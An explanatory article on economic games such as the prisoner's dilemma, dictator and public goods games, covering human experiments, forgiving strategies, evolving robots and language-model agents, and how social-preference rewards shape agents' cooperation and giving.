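# Teaching machines to share and cooperate through games

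## The games, and how people play them

Economic games are small decision problems about money. Each player picks an action, and a formula that all the players know sets their payments based on those actions. Economists have run such games with paid volunteers for decades to learn when people cooperate, share and punish. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use the same games to train agents to cooperate or give, and to check whether the training worked. In this work, an agent is any program that chooses actions in a game, whether a fixed one-line rule, a small neural network, or a large language model of the kind behind chatbots.

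The rules of these games let anyone work out what a player interested only in its own payment would do. Researchers can then measure how much a player gives up beyond that and compare it with what people give up in laboratory experiments. But the same friendly action can have very different causes. A player may cooperate today out of self-interest, because its partner will return the favour tomorrow. Generosity means giving something up for another player when nothing can come back. Researchers use the broader term "prosocial" for any behaviour that benefits others, whatever its cause.

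### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Two players choose at the same moment, and neither knows what the other will do. To cooperate is to choose the action that serves the pair at a cost to oneself. To defect is to choose the action that pays oneself more at the other's expense. The customary payoffs, which the teaching page *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* also uses, are these, with the row player's points first:

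| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player whose partner cooperates earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. So defecting earns more either way. The same is true for the partner, so two players who each look after themselves get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

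The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* writes the same matrix in letters, with R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Work on repeated play usually adds the condition that 2R exceeds T + S (here 6 against 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The game belongs to a wider family that economists call social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

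In a one-shot game, which is played only once, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate, but repetition can provide one. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two players play another, and that the partner follows the grim trigger rule, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two totals are equal at δ = 0.5. Above that value, cooperating earns more, so even a player who cares only about their own payoff has a reason to cooperate. At δ = 0.7, for instance, the expected totals are 10 for cooperating and about 7.3 for defecting, while at δ = 0.1 they are about 3.3 and 5.1.

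The players must be uncertain about when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Play in the round before then cannot affect the last round, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. To avoid it in the laboratory, Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used a random rule to decide after each round whether the game continued, and ran games of fixed length as a control. The prospect of further rounds reduced opportunistic play significantly, by about as much as the theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from many such experiments. People cooperated more often where repetition could make cooperation an equilibrium, meaning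 a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

*Facing the Grim Truth* isolates the self-interested part of cooperation by having people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against computer programs. Cooperating earned players more if and only if the chance of another round was above 0.5. In the first round, 9.5% of players cooperated when that chance was 0.1, and 76% did when it was 0.7. The players responded to the odds much more sharply than people do when they play against other people.

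A robot has no use for money, so the 76% can hardly have cooperated out of concern for its earnings. As far as one can tell, they cooperated to earn more in later rounds. This matters for research on machines in the repeated game, because an agent with no regard for its partner can still cooperate round after round if the game is expected to go on long enough. A high cooperation rate there is evidence that the agent has found an arrangement that benefits it, but doesn't show what the agent would do if the benefit stopped.

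### Ultimatum, trust and dictator games

Three games about dividing money differ mainly in what the other person can do in reply.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say 10 dollars. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; if the responder refuses, neither receives anything. According to *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), which reviews the experimental record, proposers offer 40% on average, most of them share equally, and most responders reject offers of 20% or less. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept a single cent, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more.

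These offers look fair, but they are also prudent. A proposer who tries to keep 80% of the sum will usually be refused and get nothing, and so earns less than 40% on average, while an accepted offer of 40% leaves the proposer with 60%. Offers in the ultimatum game therefore cannot show whether a proposer likes fairness or fears a refusal.

In the trust game, an investor receives, for example, 10 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends all 10, the trustee has 30, and returning 15 would leave the investor better off than at the start. A self-interested trustee would keep the 30, and an investor who expects that would send nothing. In practice, investors usually send something. The amount reflects both their goodwill and their trust that the trustee will return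 some of the money. The trustee's decision is closer to plain giving, since the game ends there, but it may also be a way of returning the investor's favour.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. Robert Forsythe and colleagues gave the game its present form in 1994 to see how much players would still offer in the ultimatum game if the responder could not refuse. In the standard version, the players are anonymous to each other and play only once, so the recipient cannot retaliate or repay, and the dictator has no future partner to impress. Giving only loses the dictator money, which is why this version has become the usual test of generosity. A player who cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma purely for profit would give nothing in this game.

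The standard human figures come from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis that pools many separate experiments and covers more than 20,000 individual decisions. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% of them gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half, and about 5% gave everything. The remaining two fifths or so chose other amounts. The average describes rather few people, so a program that always gave 28% would match the human mean but miss the two most common choices, keeping everything and splitting evenly.

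These figures depend partly on the set-up. Engel found that dictators keep a larger share when the sum is larger, and they also give less when they feel that they have earned the money. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined the meta-analysis in 2014 and judged it robust with one important exception. Engel had found no significant effect of letting the dictator also take money from the recipient, but they found that this option clearly lowers giving. Economists also disagree about how much of the giving reflects concern for the recipient and how much reflects a wish not to look greedy. The 28% average is therefore a benchmark only for the usual version of the game. It is well below the 40% average in the ultimatum game, which suggests that fear of refusal accounts for a fair part of ultimatum offers, though the two averages come from different collections of experiments.

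### The public goods game

Many situations that call for cooperation involve more than two parties, and the public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides the result equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. With n players, an endowment of y tokens and a multiplier m, a player who contributes g tokens receives

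payment = y − g + (m/n) × (total of all contributions).

The ratio m/n, called the marginal per-capita return, is what each player gets back for every token that anyone contributes. The dilemma exists whenever m/n is below 1, so a contributor loses on every token, and m is above 1, so the group as a whole gains on every token.

With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, the marginal per-capita return is 1.6/4 = 0.4. Each token put in the pool returns 0.4 to every player, 1.6 in all, so its contributor loses 0.6 net. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the outcomes are as follows.

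| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

The player who earns 44 is free riding, which means taking a share of the pool without contributing to it. Free riding earns more than contributing in every row of the table, 44 instead of 32 when the others contribute and 20 instead of 8 when they do not. Still, everyone earns more in the top row than in the bottom one.

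People tend to contribute less as a public goods game goes on. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) reports a survey of twelve experiments in which free riding was the most profitable action in every round. In the early rounds, the average contribution was between 40% and 60% of the endowment. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing, and many of the others contributed close to nothing.

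The decline may show people slowly learning where their interest lies. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) offer another explanation in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* and designed an experiment to test it. They recruited 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them economists, and put them into groups of four with the example's parameters of 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each student made an ordinary contribution decision. Each also filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20. A die then picked one member of each group, whose table determined their contribution based on what the other three had actually given, so any line of the table could cost real money. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

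Judging by their tables, half of the students (22 of 44) were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. Thirteen, about 30%, wrote zero on every line. Six had a hump-shaped pattern: they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. Three fitted none of these patterns. The conditional cooperators also tended to favour themselves. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and only 11.9% of the 22 students' entries were higher than what the others were giving.

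With such a mixture of types, contributions can collapse even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose one free rider plays with three people who each give 10 tokens in the first round and afterwards match the average of what the other players gave in the previous round. Each of the three sees two people giving 10 and one giving 0, so each gives the average, 6.7, in the second round. They then give 4.4 in the third round, 3.0 in the fourth and about a quarter of a token in the tenth. Real conditional cooperators give a little less than the average, so their contributions would fall faster. Fischbacher and colleagues call their interpretation tentative, and it rests on 44 undergraduates in one city and on the assumption that people's schedules don't change with experience. Still, it explains how a group in which most members are willing to cooperate can end up with almost no cooperation.

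Conditional cooperation falls somewhere between generosity and self-interest. In a one-shot game with no reputation at stake, a conditional cooperator gives up money that a free rider would keep. But the giving depends on what others do, and a conditional cooperator among free riders soon behaves just as they do.

### Punishment

When conditional cooperators can respond to a free rider only by withholding their own contributions, they also hurt each other. Fehr and Gächter gave them a way to punish individual players. Their experiment, with 112 students in Zurich, again used groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Every participant played ten rounds of the plain game and ten rounds with a punishment stage, and the order varied between sessions. In the punishment stage, players saw what each group member had contributed and could assign up to ten points to any of them. Each point removed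 10% of the target's earnings from that round. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9, and ten cost 30.

Some participants stayed with the same three partners for all ten rounds. For the others, the experimenters shuffled the groups at random after every round, so a punisher would almost certainly never benefit if the target later contributed more. Even in the fixed groups, the screens listed contributions in random order so that players could not follow one person from round to round. Under these rules, a player who cared only about money would never punish, and would never contribute if they expected no punishment.

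| Average contribution, in tokens out of 20 | All ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Shuffled groups, with punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed groups, with punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of participants contributed their entire endowment in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Punishment points went mostly to those who gave less than the others. A player in the fixed groups who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the average of the rest received 6.8 points on average. In the worked example, that penalty would cut the lone free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14, well below the 32 earned by contributing.

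Punishment lowered average earnings in the early rounds. Earnings with punishment were higher than without it from the fourth round onwards in the fixed groups, but only in the last two rounds in the shuffled groups. By the final round, they were roughly 20% higher in the fixed groups and 10% higher in the shuffled groups.

The experiment contains two kinds of prosocial behaviour, contributing and punishing. Contributions made under threat of punishment are weak evidence of goodwill, since free riding was no longer profitable. Punishing is harder to explain as self-interest, at least in the shuffled groups, where the punisher paid for it and the benefit went to strangers in later groups. This behaviour is now called *altruistic punishment*, and *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) argues that kinship, signalling and the expectation of returned favours cannot explain such cooperation among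 people who will never meet again. Anger may be a simpler motive than altruism, though. Fehr and Gächter themselves attribute the willingness to punish to a strong dislike of being the "sucker" who cooperates while others free ride.

### Two kinds of artificial player

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its settings so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely in similar situations. Over thousands or millions of rounds, this moves it towards a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less than immediate ones. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the situation might be what both players did in the previous round, and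 the reward might be the points from the table. A learner that is rewarded only with its own points, and meets partners who never react to what it does, will settle on defecting, because defecting earns more against each of them. However, the designer can choose what counts as reward, which an economist cannot do with a human volunteer.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and after each batch of predictions its developers adjust its billions of internal weights to make the right continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it is unreliable as an assistant and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then post-train it to answer questions. They typically start with example conversations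 that contain good replies, then apply reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from human ratings, another model's ratings, or an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. To have the finished model play a dictator game, a researcher writes the rules into the prompt, asks how much the model gives, and reads the amount from the reply. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the researcher can ask the same question a hundred times and compare the spread of answers with the spread in a group of people.

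## Generous rules in repeated games, and selection among them

The oldest way to make an artificial player cooperate involves no training. A researcher writes down a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such as the grim trigger, and the agent follows it in every match. Alternatively, the researcher starts with many rules and applies selection, copying those that score well and dropping those that score badly.

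### Axelrod's tournaments and tit for tat

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and readers of computer hobby magazines to send him programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. The program with the highest average score won.

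The first tournament had 14 entries. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Tit for tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 entries. Entrants in the second tournament did not know how long the matches would last, so they could not plan to defect in the last round.

Tit for tat defects only after its partner has defected, so it can never outscore the partner within a match. It won by earning close to 3 points a round with most partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it returns to cooperating when the partner does, it does not try to beat the partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

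Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions, and most of the rest went to a related program by Otto Borufsen with extra steps for escaping mutual retaliation. The field suited such programs, with about 75% of all moves cooperative, because many entrants knew the first result and had written programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 programs, computer-trained strategies took most of the top places, and tit for tat was not in the top 16. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, likewise concluded that tit for tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the exact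 payoffs.

### What one mistake does

Axelrod's programs always played the move their rules specified. Suppose instead that players occasionally make mistakes. Here, two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate until A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **B** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

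In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each alternately earns 5 and 0 points, an average of 2.5 per round. Only another mistake can end this pattern. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on, earning 1 point each per round, until another mistake.

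Over a very long match, the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points a round, the same as two players would earn by choosing each move with a coin toss. Rarer mistakes do not raise this long-run average, because they start fewer feuds but also end fewer. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low error rates. Knight and colleagues found that an error rate of 1% is enough to push it out of the top ten in Axelrod's second tournament.

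### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was a measure of unconditional generosity. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of rules that made errors, and, as Grim (1996) notes in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat did not triumph there in the end. A more forgiving version did, now known as generous tit for tat. It always cooperates after the partner has cooperated. After a defection, it cooperates anyway with probability

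q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2. A player following the rule therefore forgives each defection with probability 1/3.

Each term is the largest q that prevents one way of taking advantage of the generous player. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 2 points. With probability 1 − q, the generous player retaliates in the next round, and the partner loses R − S = 3 points. The single defection gains nothing on average if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects in every round earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. That is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if q is at most 1/2. When q is set to the smaller term, neither kind of defection earns more than cooperating.

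Forgiving one defection in three is enough to repair nearly all the damage from mistakes. After a mistake, two generous players go through an average of two retaliations before cooperation resumes. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, they average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 3 if neither erred.

Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner who works this out can defect every second round without penalty and average 4 points a round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that generous tit for tat prevents this by forgiving at random, though in evolving populations win-stay, lose-shift later overtakes it. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a poor one. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, both get a poor payoff,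 and both return to cooperation.

How much a player can forgive depends on how much cooperation is worth. If mutual cooperation paid 4 points instead of 3, the formula would allow a player to forgive three defections in four. At 2.5 points, it would allow none. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found a similar dependence when players take turns. In that game, errors make forgiveness essential, but others can exploit it when cooperation is not valuable enough, and it fails in a population that exploiters already dominate. Forgiving a player who always defects only loses points. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* calculated that plain tit for tat, which never forgives, has the largest advantage over a lone defector of any reciprocal rule when a player's dealings with one partner do not affect how it treats another.

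### Generous rules in evolving populations

Generous tit for tat loses every long match against a constant defector, scoring about 0.67 points a round to the defector's 2.33. Its survival under selection therefore needs an explanation.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give one for a family of rules that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012, called zero-determinant strategies. A player who uses one of them fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does. For the generous members of the family, the relation is

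R − partner's score = χ × (R − own score), with χ between 0 and 1.

With χ = 1/2, a partner who ends up 1 point below R leaves the generous player 2 points below it. The generous player never earns more than the partner. But the partner cannot earn more than R, and earns R only if the generous player does too, so the partner does best by cooperating. Extortionate members of the family instead secure the larger share of whatever the pair earns above mutual defection.

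Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 players in which individuals tended to copy higher-scoring ones and new rules appeared at random. Populations that began with extortionate rules moved to generous ones. When new rules could be any that depend only on the previous round, the populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. In a large population, a player's score depends on its matches with everyone. Generous players earn R with one another, while a defector who beats each of them still earns less than R. Defectors dominated in very small populations, where lowering a rival's score helps a player almost as much as raising its own.

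A rule that is too generous loses its protection against other rules. Stewart and Plotkin proved that when selection is weak, meaning that scores only slightly affect who copies whom, no other rule has a selective advantage over a generous zero-determinant strategy if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) in a population of N players. This threshold is 0.8 for three players and approaches 1/2 in large populations. In their version of the game, where cooperating costs C and gives the partner B, generous tit for tat has χ = 0. Its partner earns R whether it cooperates or defects, so the partner loses nothing by defecting.

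Generous rules also do well in Axelrod's setting. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's earlier tournament to Axelrod's field, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first, generous tit for tat third and tit for tat fourth. Experiments with human partners have given mixed results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that generosity earned more than extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the reverse for long games in which people knew they faced a computer.

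### Robots that share food

Forgiveness benefits a player because partners respond to it. Selection can also favour giving that is never returned, if the recipients are the giver's relatives. The biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that a helpful behaviour spreads when rb > c, where c is the helper's loss, b is the recipient's gain, and r is their genetic relatedness. Biologists can seldom measure b and c in animals, but in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set both by hand in a simulation of small wheeled robots.

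Eight robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A small neural network with 33 connection weights controlled each robot, and one of its outputs decided whether the robot kept a delivered item or shared it. A robot gained c from each item it kept. When it shared an item, it gained nothing and the other seven split a benefit of b. The weights served as genes, and a robot's chance of passing them on rose with its own total from food kept and food received. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots, and selection ran for 500 generations.

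The researchers set relatedness by cloning robots within groups. For instance, in a group of seven clones and one stranger, the chance that a robot's randomly chosen groupmate is its clone averages 0.75, so r = 0.75. They ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations of five relatedness levels and five cost-to-benefit ratios.

Sharing became common whenever relatedness (r) was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b), and rare whenever it was smaller. When r equaled c/b, the robots shared about half of their food, as they had at the start, and populations diverged at random. Even when the cost was only 1% of the benefit, unrelated robots shared almost nothing. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with random partners also evolved to help less often than chance, while robots paired with clones helped a great deal.

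The robots in Waibel's experiment had no memory and could not recognise relatives, so they could neither return favours nor direct food to their clones. Sharing spread because the recipients often carried the same genes for it, although it looks like a gift in the dictator game.

### Language-model agents under selection

With language models, agents can inherit ordinary text. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) gave each of 30 agents a sentence of about ten words describing its personality. They asked Meta's language model Llama 2 what a person with that personality would do after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. The answers became the agent's fixed strategy. The agents played 20-round matches with a 5% error rate, and higher scores brought more offspring. Occasionally, the model rewrote an offspring's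 sentence to sound slightly more cooperative or more selfish, choosing the direction at random.

Over 15 runs of 1,000 generations, agents cooperated in 31% of moves on average. This is low, given that mutual cooperation earned 4 points and defecting on a cooperator earned only 5. In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe in detail, cooperation stayed near 5% for about 300 generations, climbed to about 75% by generation 850 and fell to 15% within another 50 generations. Cooperation averaged 50% in a control version that mutated the 16 moves directly. Populations that evolved through written descriptions stagnated for long periods and then changed abruptly. Suzuki and Arita attribute this difference from the control to the wording, since changing a phrase may alter behaviour slightly or completely. The way Llama 2 translated descriptions into moves may also have reduced cooperation, since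 even the most cooperative starting description produced cooperation only about 70% of the time.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used the donor game, another social dilemma. In each round, a donor decides how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so the recipient could not return the favour. But the donor saw how much the recipient had last given and to whom, how much that partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. Agents could therefore reward a good reputation and tell a stingy recipient from one that had withheld help from a stingy partner.

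Each generation had 12 agents, all running on the same model and prompted to maximise their own final resources. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs. On average, donations grew across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed inconsistently with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and shrank in all five runs with GPT-4o. Two of the five Claude runs failed. They began with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three successful runs began at 50% or more. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups starting below some threshold will end in mutual defection, though five runs are little evidence for this.

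They also let donors spend some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and became somewhat richer on average. Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer. So punishment, which sustained contributions in Fehr and Gächter's groups, can also impoverish a population that uses it too often.

It is unclear how much of Claude's rise came from selection. Newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may have made each strategy slightly more generous as it rewrote it. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a neutral condition without selection. Its agents also do not know the rules of their market, so they cannot plan around them. But a market is a different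 game, so this control does not establish what caused the rise in the donor game.

In this work, "generous" describes a pattern of moves. An agent playing generous tit for tat gives something up each time it forgives a constant defector, so the rule survives selection only if forgiving benefits the agent in its other matches. Similarly, the robots' sharing survives only if enough of the food reaches robots with copies of the same genes.

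## Rewarding an agent for how others fare

Selection keeps generous behaviour only where it benefits the agent or its relatives. A designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning does not need such a benefit, because the designer writes the reward and can include in it whatever the other players receive. Researchers call a term of this kind a social preference. The game awards points as before, and the training program adds the social term to them before the agent learns from the total.

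### The formulas

The simplest social preference is plain benevolence:

utility = own reward + w × average reward of the others.

At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1, a point for the average other player counts as much as a point of its own.

Social value orientation comes from psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, express it as an angle θ:

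utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × average reward of the others.

An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs its own and the others' rewards equally, and one at 90° counts only the others' rewards. A negative angle rewards the agent for other players' losses. Dividing the formula by cos θ does not change which action scores best, so below 90° the formula is equivalent to plain benevolence with w = tan θ.

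In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) use the angle as a target instead. They calculate the angle that the players' actual rewards form, then reduce the agent's reward by a penalty that grows with that angle's distance from the target. Under the cosine formula, an agent with a positive angle always scores higher when the others get more, but here its score can fall if the others' rewards push the angle past the target.

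Inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, depends on the differences between players. For player i in a group of N,

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other players j. The α term is a penalty for being behind others, and the β term is a penalty for being ahead of them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, brought this formula into reinforcement learning and nicknamed the two penalties envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β in most people, though later evidence is mixed.

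### The prisoner's dilemma with a social term

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a benevolent agent has these utilities:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 + w |

If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so cooperating is the better reply when w is above 2/3. If the partner defects, the agent loses only 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so cooperating is the better reply when w is above 1/4.

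Below 1/4, defection dominates, as it does for a selfish player. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent's best reply is the opposite of its partner's move, so two such agents settle with one cooperating and scoring 0 points while the other defects and scores 5. Above 2/3, cooperation dominates.

An agent can be exploited if the weight w it puts on its partner's points is above 2/3. Against a partner who always defects, it earns 0 points a round and the partner earns 5, whereas generous tit for tat limits the same partner to 2.33. More training does not help, because the agent's own reward is higher when it is exploited. At w = 1, its reward is 5 for being exploited and 2 for defecting in return.

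The two thresholds correspond to angles of about 14° and 34°. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in a video-game version of the dilemma with the same payoffs. Players in this game collect tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet. The agents learned unconditional strategies, and those with higher angles cooperated more. The researchers then trained a selfish agent against this population, and it learned to defect on everyone. In a stag hunt, where the most profitable reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, a selfish agent trained in the same way learned to cooperate mostly with cooperators.

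Inequity aversion makes cooperation depend on the partner. An agent that defects on a cooperator finishes 5 points ahead, so its utility is 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, that is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Against a defector, cooperating earns nothing and leaves the agent 5 points behind, which is worse than the 1 point from mutual defection. So an agent with enough guilt does best by matching its partner's move, much like the conditional cooperators in Zurich. But two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection, since neither gains by switching alone.

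### How much such agents would give

In the dictator game, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. A benevolent agent therefore keeps everything if w is below 1 and gives everything away if w is above 1. At w = 0.8, it would cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma but give nothing in the dictator game. It cooperates because each point it gives up brings the partner more than a point, while in the dictator game the recipient gains only one. Even unconditional cooperation is therefore poor evidence that an agent will be generous in the dictator game.

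An inequity-averse dictator who gives away a share x of the money, up to half, keeps 1 − x and is ahead by 1 − 2x. Its utility is

(1 − x) − β(1 − 2x) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)x.

This is a straight line in x. If β is below 1/2, the line slopes down and the agent gives nothing. If β is above 1/2, the line slopes up until x reaches one half, so the agent gives half. Giving more would leave it with less than the recipient and lower its utility. The agent is indifferent between amounts from zero to one half only when β is exactly 1/2. Hughes and colleagues cite the finding that most people give between 10% and 50% as support for inequity aversion, but the linear formula they use predicts gifts of either nothing or half.

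A population of agents could still match the human average of 28% if 56% of them gave half and the rest gave nothing. But in Engel's data, far fewer than 56% of dictators gave exactly half, and many gave amounts that the formula rules out.

Gifts in between require a curved utility. Economists often use one with constant elasticity of substitution:

utility = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

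Here a is the weight on the agent's own money, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much the agent cares about balance, with lower values meaning it cares more. At ρ = 1 the formula is linear, so the dictator again gives all or nothing. At lower values, each extra unit counts for less when it goes to whoever already has more. The ratio of the gift to what the dictator keeps is then ((1 − a)/a)^(1/(1 − ρ)). An agent with a = 0.72 gives about 13% at ρ = 0.5, 28% at ρ = 0 (where the formula becomes own^a × other's^(1 − a)) and 38% at ρ = −1. As ρ falls further, the gift approaches half.

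### Training agents as dictators

Hughes and colleagues built a dictator game into a small simulated world. Two agents were in separate rooms, one of which held all the apples. The agent in that room could press a button that sent every apple it had not yet eaten to the other room. Selfish learners had no reason to press it and did not learn to. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed it significantly more often, although this could only reduce the number of apples they ate. In another version, agents with the envy penalty learned to destroy a richer neighbour's apples, which gained them nothing.

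*Altruism and Selfishness in Believable Game Agents* (Daylamani-Zad and Angelides, 2021) is based on a human experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, who varied how much tokens were worth when kept or given away. Suppose a dictator can split 40 tokens with another player, and each token is worth three points if kept but one if given. A selfish dictator keeps them all, and so does one who wants to maximise the total, since the pair then earns 120 points. A dictator who wants equal payoffs keeps 10 tokens and gives 30, so each player gets 30 points and the total falls by half. Andreoni and Miller found that over 98% of their participants chose consistently enough to fit some utility function. Selfish participants were the most common, followed by those who equalised payoffs and then those who maximised the total.

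Daylamani-Zad and Angelides trained one agent of each type on 11 such budgets. The selfish agent's reward was the share it kept. The equaliser's reward fell as the gap between the two payoffs grew. The total-maximiser was rewarded for keeping everything when the price of giving was above 1, giving everything when it was below 1, and splitting evenly when it was 1. All three agents reached the maximum reward, and in 50 test rounds each divided the tokens as its type should. This was a modest test of learning, because each reward function nearly specified the correct division and the agents were tested on the same 11 budgets they had trained on.

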